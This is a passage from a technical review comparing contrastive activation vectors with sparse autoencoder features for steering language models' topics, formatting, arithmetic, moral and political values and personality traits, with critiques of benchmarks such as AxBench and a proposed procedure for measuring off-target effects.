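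In AxBench, Wu and colleagues chose a strength for each concept, but the researchers also state that it used one strength for all features and present their own separate strengths as an improvement. Strength doesn't seem to explain the gain anyway. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features and those features' Neuronpedia labels, the scores were close to the published ones.

The choice of features seems to explain part of the result. Another test kept Neuronpedia's labels but steered with features selected by the paper's own procedure. These beat random features, even without the filter on output scores. Perhaps a feature that closely tracks a popular topic is more likely to produce it. If so, the procedure may help less with a value that has no tag, or one that people rarely discuss by name.

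The method also did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the available autoencoders. However, the automatic judge sometimes scored the features too harshly. For example, when steered with a feature for the tag "training", the model drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept.

### Formatting and arithmetic

Tests on other tasks give mixed results. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) compared a contrastive vector with single features on formatting rules and arithmetic. For formatting, the positive prompts included a rule, such as answering in JSON (a structured data format), and the negative prompts were the same without it. To find features, Xie took those most active at the last token of the positive prompts and removed any that were also among the most active on the negative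 prompts. Xie then steered Gemma-2-9B without the rule in the prompt.

| Answers that followed the rule | Contrastive vector | Best feature |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 97.6% | 43.9% |
| All lower case | 95.6% | 92.2% |
| All upper case | 65.5% | 81.6% |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of 80 to 90 prompts, so the lower-case difference is only about three answers. The other two differences are large but in opposite directions. The feature used for JSON did worse than adding the word "JSON" to the end of the prompt, which gave 67.1%, while the feature used for upper case did better than the written rule, which gave 70.1%. The upper-case feature's label was about rules and obligations in user agreements, so a search of the labels for capital letters would have missed it.

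Sparse autoencoder features did not help with a rule about including particular words. The same features were most active with and without the rule, so Xie had none to select for steering.

For arithmetic, the positive prompts began with eight worked examples. Steering with a feature at constant strength made the model write "Since Since Since", so Xie let the strength decay as the model wrote:

α_t = α / (1 + ωt)^k

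where t counts the tokens written so far, α is the initial strength, and ω and k set how quickly it falls. With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the strength is 400 for the first token, 119 for the second, 50 for the third and about 2 for the eleventh.

With this schedule, the feature beat the contrastive vector on all four sets of word problems in Gemma-2-2B and on three of four in Gemma-2-9B. The largest gap was on SVAMP, where the larger model got 70.8% right with the feature and 56.0% with the contrastive vector. It got 64.7% without steering, so the contrastive vector lowered its accuracy. On GSM8K, a harder set, the contrastive vector scored higher in the same model, 58.7% to 52.2%. The feature's figures are slightly inflated because Xie reports whichever k scored higher on each set, which was k = 3 on GSM8K and k = 4 on SVAMP.

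The edits produced these gains mostly by changing the first word of the answer, and Xie got almost the same accuracy by typing that word after the prompt. In the larger model, the contrastive vector made answers start with "First", and typing "First" gave 58.2% on GSM8K. Typing "to", the word that corresponds to the feature, gave 68.3% on SVAMP. The arithmetic results are therefore better evidence of which opening words help than of which method steers better.

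Contrastive vectors look much stronger than autoencoder-based steering at making a model answer in a chosen language, but the two were tested at different layers. On CLaS-Bench, a contrastive vector applied at layer 20 scored 84.5, while a difference of means computed with an autoencoder and applied at layer 25 scored 42.3. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), who discuss these results in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, conclude that the gap favours that particular contrastive setup and can't be attributed to the autoencoder.

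### Both tools under one procedure

In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (July 2026) tested both tools with the same procedure. The 20 targets were eleven everyday things, such as cats and coffee; seven moods and styles, such as angry or flattering; refusing to answer; and answering with nonsense. They built every direction from 16 prompts per target, with matching neutral prompts as negatives for the contrastive vectors. For the autoencoder, they found the features consistently active on the 16 prompts, tried each one and kept whichever steered best.

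The models answered everyday questions unrelated to the target behaviour. Another language model counted an answer as a success if it showed that behaviour and was still readable. The table shows the success rates for Gemma-2-9B when the activations came from the last token of a prompt describing the behaviour.

| Target | Contrastive vector | Best feature |
|---|---|---|
| Moods and styles | 0.934 | 0.833 |
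| Things | 0.709 | 0.761 |
| Nonsense | 0.886 | 0.629 |
| Refusal | 0.537 | 0.588 |
| Average | 0.767 | 0.702 |

The contrastive vector and the feature both did well here, with success rates of 0.767 and 0.702, but these scores aren't comparable with AxBench's because an answer could ignore the question and still succeed. Changing which activations the researchers used had a much larger effect than changing the tool. When they averaged over the tokens of answers that already showed the target behaviour, the success rate fell to 0.324 for the vector and 0.207 for the feature.

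Ye and colleagues argue that the moment when a model is about to do something provides a more useful signal than text in which it has already done it. They tested this on 16 simple tasks, such as giving the antonym of a word. Vectors taken from just before the answer steered far better than vectors taken from completed pairs like "big" and "small".

Contrastive vectors may also have done badly on AxBench because of how Wu and colleagues built them. They averaged activations over all the tokens of texts that already contained the concept, written in reply to instructions that didn't mention it. This is close to the weakest method in the newer study. Andersen and Dichas did something similar when they averaged over whole sentences about loyalty and betrayal. For a value, an operator could instead instruct the model to answer as someone who holds it, then record the activation just before the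 answer starts.

Ye and colleagues also found a better negative text. Their strongest positive prompts contained an instruction and some examples, followed by a new question and the first few words of an answer. The better negative contained only the question and those first few words, so subtracting it leaves only the effect of the instruction and examples. Using it instead of their ordinary negatives raised the average success of difference-of-means vectors from 0.60 to 0.86 in Gemma and from 0.35 to 0.55 in Llama-3.1-8B.

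The comparison of the two tools is less certain than the finding about activations. The researchers report the best result over a range of layers and strengths, and they checked only the finding about activations on separate questions. The scores also depend heavily on the judge. When a different model rescored the answers, the average for the weakest source of activations in Gemma rose from 0.28 to 0.69. Another judge could easily erase or reverse the 0.065 gap between the tools.

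### Newer scores from learned edits

The highest recent scores on AxBench come from learned edits to a model's activations. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains edits to imitate what a prompt does to the activations, with a strength that varies from token to token depending on the activation. Its best version, A-PSR, edits every layer and beat both prompting and LoRA on the layer-20 concepts for both Gemma models.

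That doesn't mean it is better overall. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods, including A-PSR, on 500 concepts from the same source. For each concept they wrote 72 matched pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair have the same instruction, which fixes the main problem with AxBench's negatives. They also measured side effects beyond fluency and relevance. No form of activation steering put more of the concept into the answers than prompting did without causing more side effects. Learned edits generally gave a better tradeoff than methods without training, such as contrastive vectors and single features.

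Optimisation can improve sparse features too. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) applies AxBench's scoring to the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts learning tasks from remembering to creating. These levels are more like ways of answering than topics. Optimised sparse features scored highest on five of the six. On "understand", they scored 0.950 and contrastive activation addition scored 0.752. But an optimised edit without sparse features scored 0.907, so most of the improvement on that level seems to have come from the optimisation.

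Morise's features appear to be another exception to prompting's lead, since they beat a prompt at producing five of seven kinds of question. But for each kind, Morise reports the best result from up to 34 combinations of settings, counting only those that kept the output in the right format, while the prompt had no settings to tune. A fairer test would choose the settings on separate examples or let the operator try several prompts.

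### From topics to values

A high AxBench score may mean little for someone who wants to change a model's values, because the judge is told to focus only on whether the concept is clearly present. If the concept were fairness, an answer that mocked fairness could get full marks. Choosing the fairer option without mentioning fairness could get 0 for the concept, and therefore 0 overall, so an intervention that changed a model's choices but not its vocabulary could rank last.

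The relevance rating would miss some of the damage that matters for values. It measures only whether the answer is on the same topic as the instruction, regardless of how informative it is. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study, the career advice that ignored the user's dependants was clearly related to the question, so it could have received the top relevance score.

AxBench also tests only whether a method can add a concept, but an operator may want to weaken a value. A vector that raises a value's score when added may not lower it when subtracted, as Andersen and Dichas found for loyalty.

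Some lessons probably carry over to values. There is no obvious reason why the loss of relevance at higher strengths would be limited to topics. Studies by Poole and Jahanbakhsh and by Andersen and Dichas showed that prompting is also a hard baseline to beat for values.

The ranking of contrastive vectors and features is less likely to carry over to values. In Ye and colleagues' results for Gemma, the feature was ahead by 0.05 on things and behind by 0.10 on moods and styles. Soo and colleagues' results on the larger Gemma model may show the same pattern, since their feature-based method lost its lead on the two targets closest to a worldview. If values behave more like styles than like things, a benchmark made of topics will overstate how well features steer values. Refusal is arguably the closest of Ye and colleagues' targets to acting on a value, and there the feature was ahead, but only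 by about four answers out of 80.

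## Tests of both methods on moral and political values

Few studies have steered a model's values with both contrastive vectors and sparse autoencoder features. The closest to a direct comparison is the moral foundations study by Yu and colleagues. A combination of ten features usually moved questionnaire scores further than the contrastive vector did, the reverse of the two methods' ranking in AxBench. However, the researchers used the contrastive vector to choose the features, and in one model steering with the features reduced general ability much more than steering with the vector.

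### Ten features against one vector

Yu and colleagues started from the vectors they had built for each moral foundation against breaches of convention. They compared each vector with the decoder direction of every feature at the same layer and kept the ten with the highest cosine similarity. Their feature-based direction is the sum of those ten, rescaled to length 1:

u = Σ_{i∈F} d_i / ‖Σ_{i∈F} d_i‖

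where F is the set of ten features and each d_i has length 1.

They steered with each direction at seven strengths, scored the questionnaire from the model's answer probabilities, and fitted a line of score against strength. A steeper line means the same increase in strength changes the score more.

In 68 of the 70 combinations of 14 models and five foundations, adding the contrastive vector steadily raised the score and subtracting it lowered the score. The effect was much larger for some foundations than for others. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each unit of the vector raised the score by 0.239 points for care, 0.191 for fairness, 0.187 for sanctity, 0.081 for loyalty and 0.041 for authority. Adding 2 units would therefore raise the care score by about half a point on the five-point scale, and the authority score by less than a tenth of a point.

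Four of the models had public autoencoders, which gives 20 combinations of model and foundation. The features had a steeper slope than the vector in 17 of them. The difference was especially clear for authority and loyalty in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the vector had barely worked.

The paper also reports a slope of 2.57 for a line fitted through the 20 pairs of results, so where the vector's slope was higher by 1, the features' slope tended to be higher by about 2.57. This doesn't mean that the features were 2.57 times as strong on average, because the line needn't pass through zero.

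Yu and colleagues suggest that alignment training has partly merged authority and loyalty with social convention in the model's activations. Subtracting the average activation for the convention texts would then remove much of what is needed to steer the model toward authority. The decoder directions don't come from that subtraction, so they could restore what it removes. If this is right, the problem is the negative texts, and a contrastive vector made with different ones might steer as well as the features do.

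Another possibility is that the features raise every score. The comparison uses only the score for the targeted foundation, so a direction that made the model agree more with all the statements would look effective for all five foundations. This could easily happen, since Andersen and Dichas's loyalty vector raised the authority score more than the loyalty score. Reporting all five scores for each push would show whether it did.

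### What the features owe to the vector

The researchers chose the features in this test for their similarity to the contrastive vector, not for their labels. They added a fixed direction instead of clamping activations, and they didn't use the autoencoder's encoder to choose the features or apply the edit. The test therefore compares a contrastive vector with a version of it rebuilt from ten directions in a dictionary.

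That makes it a hybrid like the ones that Zhao and colleagues and Soo and colleagues built, and its results also indicate that restricting a contrastive vector to a few dictionary directions can make it steer better. They provide little evidence about how well steering works when an operator searches the feature labels for "loyalty" and clamps the features that the search returns.

Yu and colleagues had a language model describe the features closest to their vectors, using passages from 50,000 web documents, and human annotators checked the descriptions. The researchers found no feature in any of the four models that they could confidently assign to loyalty, so an operator might have had none to clamp. They attribute this to the small sample of documents, since steering with the ten features did move loyalty scores. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the features assigned to authority included one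 for polite, expert-style answers and one for mentions of assistants, neither of which is an obvious choice for making a model more respectful of authority.

### Layers and units

The two methods also acted at different layers. The slopes are per unit of ρ, the size of the push as a fraction of the usual activation length. Activations are longer at later layers, so the same ρ is a larger push there, which favours a method that acts at a later layer.

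The paper gives one layer per model for its MMLU tests of general ability. The table shows these layers and the change in MMLU score, in percentage points, at ρ = −0.20.

| Model | Vector's layer | Features' layer | MMLU, vector | MMLU, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14 | 16 | −0.60 | −3.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 14 | 16 | −0.15 | −1.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3 | 16 | +0.20 | −0.14 |
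| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | – | 24 | – | −0.32 |

For the questionnaire, the researchers chose the best layer separately for each foundation, so the layers used for individual slopes may differ from these. In the Llama models, the gap is small. If activation length roughly equals the layer number, as Louapre found for Llama, the unit inflates the features' slopes by only about 14%. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the unit could explain most or all of the features' lead.

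Without that model's five results, the features still lead in at least 12 of the other 15. The choice of layers may also have favoured the vector, because the researchers could try it at every layer but had autoencoders for only every fourth one. The units are a good reason to distrust the size of the features' advantage, but probably don't explain all of it.

### Comparing at equal capability cost

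The larger problem is the damage to general ability. The table shows the paper's MMLU results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at several steering strengths, as changes in percentage points.

| ρ | Contrastive vector | Ten features |
|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | −0.60 | −3.40 |
| +0.10 | 0.00 | −1.56 |
| +0.20 | −0.30 | −3.45 |
| +0.40 | −0.70 | – |

At +0.10, the features caused more than twice as much loss as the vector did at +0.40. Comparing the two at equal ρ therefore counts the features' larger effect but leaves out their larger loss.

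A comparison at equal capability cost would start with a budget, such as a loss of 0.7 MMLU points. The operator would raise each method's strength until it used up the budget, then compare how far each had moved the questionnaire score. If the score changes in a straight line, the shift is the slope k times the largest affordable strength ρ_max. The features win if

k_features / k_vector > ρ_max,vector / ρ_max,features

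With a budget of 0.7 points, the vector could be raised to about +0.40, while the features would probably have to stay below +0.10, so their slope would have to be more than four times the vector's to outperform it. That seems more plausible for authority, where the vector barely worked, than for care.

This is only a rough estimate. The researchers ran the questionnaire only up to a ρ of 0.20, so the vector's effect might level off before 0.40. A loss of 0.7 points is 14 of the 2,000 MMLU questions, so part of it could be due to chance.

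The two sets of MMLU figures don't match either. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 62.90 in the vector test and 65.20 in the feature test, although the paper describes one fixed set of questions. With 2,000 questions, each is worth 0.05 points, but some changes in the feature test, such as −0.14, aren't multiples of 0.05. These changes are probably averages over the five foundations, in which case steering with the features for one foundation may have lowered the score by more than 3.45 points.

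A better test would use the same layer and the same questions for both methods, and include some written answers, because MMLU doesn't measure fluency. It could also set both methods to raise the authority score by the same amount, say a quarter of a point, and compare how much each one harms the model's performance.

### Transfer to Schwartz values and ideology

Yu and colleagues also tested whether steering a model's moral foundations changes its answers to other questionnaires. They used a contrastive vector with care texts as positives and authority texts as negatives, and chose the layer by its effect on the moral foundations questionnaire. They then gave the steered models a 21-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire and a single question about political views, answered on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative).

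Research on people suggests that steering a model toward care should raise its scores for universalism and benevolence, lower those for tradition and conformity, and make its answer about politics more liberal. The table shows how many of the 14 models moved as predicted on each score.

| Score | Predicted change | Models that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | up | 11 |
| Benevolence | up | 11 |
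| Self-transcendence | up | 10 |
| Tradition | down | 11 |
| Conformity | down | 10 |
| Conservation | down | 11 |
| Conservatism of political views | down | 4 |

The Schwartz scores matched the predictions in 76% of cases, but these cases aren't independent. Self-transcendence is the average of universalism and benevolence, and conservation includes tradition and conformity. The researchers also subtracted each model's average rating from its answers, so when some scores rise, others must fall.

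Tiny changes also add as much to the count as large ones. In Qwen2.5-14B's base model, benevolence rose by 0.001 points per unit of ρ, which is effectively zero. The transfer was much clearer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the slope was −1.205 for conformity and +0.354 for universalism. At a ρ of 0.20, those slopes amount to a drop of about 0.24 points in conformity and a rise of about 0.07 points in universalism.

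The answer about political views became more liberal in four models, became more conservative in six, and hardly changed in the other four, which were all trained as assistants. Yu and colleagues note that a single question is a noisy measure, and that alignment training may discourage models from stating a political position. An operator can't reliably predict from these results whether a push toward care will change a model's politics, or in which direction.

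Four models matched all seven predictions, while the base version of Mistral-7B matched none. Yu and colleagues didn't repeat the transfer tests with features, so it is unknown whether the features' stronger effect on the moral foundations questionnaire carries over to other measures of values.

### Partisan features in a base model and an assistant

Political attitudes have been tested less directly. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) steered the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and the Instruct version, which has had alignment training. The paper compares individual features with a probe direction, which comes from training a classifier on activations instead of subtracting averages. Tam trained the classifier to distinguish Republican from Democratic members of Congress using the Instruct model's activations on 190,491 of their tweets.

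*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026), an earlier paper on the same tweets, compared how well a probe direction and a difference of means separate the parties at layer 18. The probe scored 0.945 and the difference of means 0.715, where 0.5 is chance. This suggests that party averages miss much of the partisan information, but Tam didn't steer with the difference of means, so it isn't clear which direction would steer better.

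Tam trained a sparse autoencoder on the tweets and read the 30 tweets that activated each promising feature most strongly. The steering test in *The Neutral Mask* used five of these features. Two concerned policy and partisan argument, namely attacks on the Biden administration and progressive advocacy. Tam classed the other three as register, or tone: formal discourse, an institutional voice, and a style common in tweets about energy, taxes and spending. Tam added −6, −3, 0, 3 or 6 units of each feature's decoder direction at layer 18 while the models completed 12 prompts, and did the same with the probe direction.

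The anti-Biden feature clearly changed the partisan content of the base model's answers. Without steering, the model described federal diversity programmes as a good idea and a legal obligation. When steered with 6 units of the feature, it called them "a joke". The evidence for the progressive feature is weaker, because the base model's unsteered answers in the published examples already leaned progressive. The model described abortion access as a right, not a privilege, both with and without steering, and steering mainly added an argument about a ban on federal funding.

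The Instruct model gave balanced descriptions in all the published examples, whichever of the two features Tam added. At most, the framing changed slightly, for example with a mention of historical barriers faced by marginalised groups. Neither feature affected either model's advice on how to cook a steak.

It isn't clear whether the tone features changed only tone, because Tam shows steered text only for the two policy features. For the others, Tam reports the change in the activation's projection onto the probe direction. The table shows this change at 6 units, where positive numbers mean a shift toward the Republican side.

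| Direction added | Change in projection |
|---|---|
| Probe | +12.00 |
| Anti-Biden rhetoric | +1.46 |
| Progressive advocacy | −1.28 |
| Energy, taxes and spending style | +1.29 |
| Institutional voice | −1.16 |
| Formal discourse | +0.44 |

These numbers depend only on the steering strength and the overlap between each direction and the probe, so they are the same for both models and would be the same even if the text never changed. They do show that the projection is a poor measure of partisan content, since it moved almost as far for an institutional voice as for progressive advocacy. Republicans and Democrats in Congress differ in how they write as well as in what they argue for, and a probe trained on party labels responds to both differences.

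Tam concludes that alignment training cuts the causal link between partisan directions and what the model writes. But *The Amplifying Mirror* reports that the probe direction did change what the same Instruct model wrote. Tam shifted the model's activations along this direction by 15–30% of their usual length on 150 prompts. When completing a sentence about Medicare for All, a proposal for public health insurance, the model described it as fair and effective after a leftward shift and as a nightmare for taxpayers after a rightward one.

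The features may have failed in the Instruct model because they barely moved it along the partisan direction. At 6 units, the anti-Biden feature changed the projection by about an eighth as much as the probe did. The prompts may also have been formatted differently. In the earlier paper, many answers read like news articles, some with bylines, while in *The Neutral Mask* they read like replies from an assistant. Testing the features and the probe on the same prompts, at strengths that produce the same projection, would help distinguish between these explanations.

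The probe wasn't reliable either. When Tam pushed the model to the right on repealing Obamacare, it still argued against repeal, but cited medical associations. A rightward push on expanding the Supreme Court produced a complaint about a power grab by Trump and an argument that the number of justices had changed before. Some answers included invented quotations from real politicians. Tam doesn't give a success rate, so it's unclear how often the stance moved as intended.

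### Personality traits

Steering personality traits poses the same problem as steering values, since both are broad dispositions rather than topics. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, compared single features with contrastive activation addition on the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model.

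They wrote 500 pairs of sentences for each trait. Both sentences in a pair described the same situation, but one gave the reaction of someone high in the trait and the other gave the reaction of someone low in it. They looked for features that were active much more often in one kind of sentence than the other, steered the model with each candidate at several strengths, and kept those that moved its answers steadily in the right direction. The steering test was important because a feature could be active mostly in one kind of sentence without affecting the answers much. One feature for conscientiousness, for example, was active in 88.4% of the high-scoring sentences and 9.6% of the low-scoring ones, but turning it up or down hardly changed the model's answers.

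On a personality questionnaire, the chosen features could raise or lower most traits, with almost no invalid answers. The contrastive vectors could raise or lower agreeableness and openness, but could shift extraversion and conscientiousness in only one direction. They also left the model unable to answer about 20% of the questions for those last two traits. With the neuroticism vector, the model produced almost nothing meaningful.

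The result is less conclusive than it looks because the two methods weren't tested at comparable strengths. Zhang and colleagues set the features to five times their maximum activation after checking that this strength did little damage. For the vectors, they used a multiplier of 2, following earlier work on a different model, where the same multiplier may have produced much weaker steering. When steering leaves a model unable to answer the questions, the obvious next step is to reduce the strength, which might have made the vectors work in both directions. The features also had to pass a test on the model's output before the comparison, while the vectors apparently didn't.

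The study shows that careful selection can find single features that steer personality without much damage, but it doesn't rule out that contrastive vectors can do the same. As in the moral foundations study, the researchers needed contrasting texts to find the features. Two other studies of character and behaviour also use contrasting examples to identify features. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) ranks features by how much their average activations differ between contrasting texts. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) turns a probe into a steering vector through the autoencoder's decoder.

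Zhang and colleagues also ran a small pilot on an actual value, individualism against collectivism, using 320 pairs of texts. When they asked about independence and interdependence, the unsteered model's answer described both as crucial but interdependence as more important. Adding either of two features at a strength of 20 reversed this preference. Subtracting them had a smaller effect, producing answers that favoured interdependence without qualification. They tested only features, not contrastive vectors, and illustrated the effect with a few answers, so the pilot can't show which method is better for values.

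### Do the directions fit a theory of values?

*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods on 20 values from an extended version of Schwartz's theory. It tested whether steering directions form the circle that the theory predicts, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides.

With 20 values evenly spaced around the circle, neighbours are 18 degrees apart, so the theory predicts a cosine similarity of about 0.95 between the directions for neighbouring values and −1 between those for opposite values. The researchers computed a direction for each value, subtracted the average of all 20, and compared the similarity of each of the 190 pairs with the predicted one. The table shows the rank correlations for Qwen3.5-9B.

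| Method | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered activations | 0.223 | 0.125 |
| Contrastive vectors | 0.461 | 0.235 |
| Feature-based vectors | 0.507 | 0.326 |

The feature-based vectors fit the theory slightly better in the base model and somewhat better after instruction tuning. They are also derived from contrasting texts, so this test again compares a contrastive vector with a hybrid.

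Abootorabi and colleagues also trained vectors directly to produce the desired answers. These steered about as well even though their arrangement had almost no relation to the theory, so a better fit doesn't mean stronger steering. A good fit may help an operator predict the side effects. The researchers report that methods with a better fit also behaved more as the theory predicts, in that steering toward one value strengthened compatible values and weakened opposing ones.

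Whether that is desirable depends on the goal. Under Schwartz's theory, pushing a model toward one value should also shift others, so steering cannot both fit his circle of values perfectly and change only the target value.

### Choices and utilities

No study appears to have compared features with contrastive vectors on utilities fitted to a model's choices. The closest work uses only a probe direction. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had models choose which of two tasks to complete. They used the approach of Mazeika and colleagues to fit a utility to each task, then trained a probe to predict these utilities from activations.

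They then added the probe direction to Gemma-3-27B's activations on the tokens describing one task and subtracted it on the tokens describing the other. A vector only 6% as long as the usual activation raised the probability that the model chose the first task to about 0.99, and reversing the signs lowered it to about 0.01. A random direction of the same length had no effect. The method also worked when one task was harmful and the other benign.

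This effect is much stronger than those in the questionnaire studies, and the model was choosing a task to carry out rather than rating a statement. But the edit specified which task to favour, and didn't give the model a lasting preference for, say, fair outcomes over unfair ones. The same approach also failed to produce a similar effect in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B.

To test a value shift, an operator would apply the same edit to every comparison, without marking either option as better. They would then refit the utilities and check whether those of fair outcomes had risen relative to the rest. They would repeat the test with a contrastive vector, a feature chosen by its label, and a hybrid, all set to produce the same rise, and compare how much each one disturbs the model's other preferences.

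## How to check what else the intervention changes

Steering a model toward fairness may also change how it answers questions about loyalty or immigration, or how well it does arithmetic. Many researchers expect sparse autoencoder features to cause fewer of these off-target effects than contrastive vectors. The survey *From Weights to Activations* (2026) rates feature steering favourably on specificity because an operator can adjust one feature at a time, but changing a single feature can still affect many of a model's answers.

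### A procedure for measuring specificity

Specificity is the share of an intervention's total effect that falls on the value target, compared at equal effect on that target. An operator can compare a feature with a vector in five steps:

1. Test the unsteered model on the value target, related values, unrelated values and general capabilities.
2. Decide how large a change in the target to aim for, and write down which side effects would be acceptable.
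3. Try each method at a range of strengths and find the one that produces the chosen change.
4. Keep those settings fixed and repeat all the tests with new questions.
5. Steer with random directions of the same length, to see how much any push of that size changes.

If the target is fairness, related values might include care, which often goes with it, and loyalty, which can conflict with it. A liking for novelty could be the unrelated value.

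The third step, comparing side effects at an equal effect on the target value, is the most important and the easiest to skip. Suppose a vector raises fairness by 0.5 points and authority by 0.2, while a feature raises fairness by 0.1 and authority by 0.06. The feature looks more precise because it moved authority less. But if its effects grow in proportion to its strength, raising fairness by 0.5 points with the feature would raise authority by 0.3. Counting how many values changed has the same problem, because a weaker intervention leaves more values below the threshold for counting as changed.

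One way to put specificity into a single number is

S = |Δ_T| / (|Δ_T| + Σ_j |Δ_j|)

where Δ_T is the change in the target and Δ_j is the change on off-target test j. The tests use different scales, so the operator first divides each change by a standard amount, such as how much the unsteered model's score varies between differently worded prompts. If fairness rises by 0.5 of these units, care by 0.2 and authority by 0.1, then S is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63.

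Adding more off-target tests can only lower S, so S can only be compared between methods that were given the same tests. Random error also lowers S, because errors in opposite directions don't cancel when absolute changes are added. Suppose steering has no effect on 20 off-target scores, but each measured change has a standard error of 0.05. The scores will appear to change by about 0.04 each on average, or 0.8 in total. If the target score changes by 0.5, S will be about 0.38 instead of 1. The operator should therefore report each change with its uncertainty, and not only S.

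Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, carried out much of this procedure for contrastive vectors. For seven behaviours, including sycophancy and corrigibility, in four models, Raj looked for the strength that changed the behaviour most without exceeding a budget for lost accuracy on three benchmarks. For example, a strength was within a budget of 3 percentage points only if the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed above −3 points on every benchmark. Raj then fixed the settings and tested them on new questions.

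The effects on the targets replicated closely, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the original and new results. The capability results were less reliable. Of the settings that had originally changed the behaviour and stayed within budget, 37.5% did so again on new questions with a budget of 1 point, 72.7% with 3 points and 76.8% with 5.

Some of the failures at 1 point probably happened because the tests were too small. One benchmark had 1,172 new questions. If steering changed whether the model's answer was right on 3% of them, with equal gains and losses, the lower end of the interval would already be close to −1 point. An operator who wants to guarantee that the loss is very small needs several thousand questions. Some settings that stayed within budget on the three benchmarks still lowered scores on tests that Raj had held back, so staying within budget didn't guarantee that other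 abilities were intact.

Raj's controls included random directions of the same length, vectors computed after shuffling the labels of the positive and negative texts, and controls that changed the model's output on unrelated text as much as the real vector did. The real vectors had much larger effects on their targets than any of these. The third kind of control is especially useful for judging specificity, because the side effects are equal and only the effects on the target need to be compared.

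### Why some spillover is normal

People's values are correlated. Someone who values achievement, for example, is more likely to value power. Language models learn from what people write, so they may well represent such values in similar ways. Yu and colleagues' care-against-authority vector also shifted most models' Schwartz values. An intervention that raised benevolence without changing universalism might be suspicious, because it could have captured something narrower, such as a friendly tone.

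Before deciding that a side effect is a malfunction, the operator needs to predict how much spillover is normal. A good baseline is a prompt that changes the target value by the same amount. If the prompt also shifts a related value, some of the spillover may come from how the model links the two values rather than from the steering method. The cosine similarity between two steering vectors is a weaker guide. In Raj's experiments, it only modestly predicted how much steering one behaviour changed another.

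Capability benchmarks such as MMLU can miss the side effects that matter most when steering values, such as a large change in a model's political views. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark for side effects of steering, found the largest off-target changes in social behaviours, such as sycophancy, and in normative judgement, which covers everyday morality and political views. These changes exceeded 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and were about 5% in the other models, while reasoning was hardly affected. Political views moved in different directions in different models.

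### Twenty-nine features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) gave the first detailed evidence on the side effects of steering with features. The researchers chose 29 features related to social bias and politics from the 34-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. They added a constant amount of each feature's direction to the model's activations on both the user's question and the answer. They ran the same tests on every feature: two capability benchmarks, the BBQ benchmark (which measures nine kinds of social bias), and multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

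Capabilities stayed roughly intact for all 29 features at steering factors from −5 to 5 and fell sharply beyond that range. But there were large off-target effects even within it. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, as its label suggests. It also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration raised it by only 3.9%. (These appear to be percentage points, since the post describes a fall from 25% to nearly zero as a decrease of 25%.)

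The immigration feature is active on text about foreigners taking jobs from native workers, so it may be too narrow to affect general attitudes to immigration. Even so, an operator who relied on the labels would have picked the wrong feature. The "gender bias awareness" feature raised the age-bias score (by 13%) more than the gender-bias score (by 10%), although it isn't necessarily active on text about age.

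Two other features had broad effects that an operator might want. "Neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance" both tended to lower bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. At a steering factor of 5, "multiple perspectives and balance" cut age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% without reducing accuracy on the benchmark, while "neutrality and impartiality" slightly reduced accuracy.

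The effects of the political neutrality features were harder to interpret. One raised anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic counts as neutral. But if each question had two options, a model answering at random would also score 50%. Written answers would show whether Claude had become more balanced or had stopped taking account of the question.

Durmus and colleagues (2024) didn't test contrastive vectors, but they compared features with prompts that told Claude to hold a certain view. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* gives the results for five prompts on each topic. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the answers differed between a prompt in favour of abortion rights or immigration and one against, next to the changes for the anti-abortion feature.

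| Intervention | Change on its own topic | Change on the other topic |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-abortion feature | +50 | +21.6 |
| Abortion prompts, "strongly" for to "strongly" against | +55.0 | +7.6 |
| Abortion prompts, "generally" for to "generally" against | +70.2 | +35.2 |
| Immigration prompts, "strongly" for to "strongly" against | +48.8 | +12.3 |
| Immigration prompts, "generally" for to "cautious" | +47.6 | +22.3 |

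Three of the four pairs of prompts affected their own topic about as much as the feature did. Two of these affected the other topic much less than the feature did, and one affected it about as much. The lowest figure partly reflects the unusually high starting level of the "strongly" pair. Claude gave anti-immigration answers 41% of the time when told to support abortion rights strongly, but only 16% when told to support them generally. Anthropic concluded from these limited tests that prompts and features were about equally specific, and the tests give no evidence that the feature was more precise.

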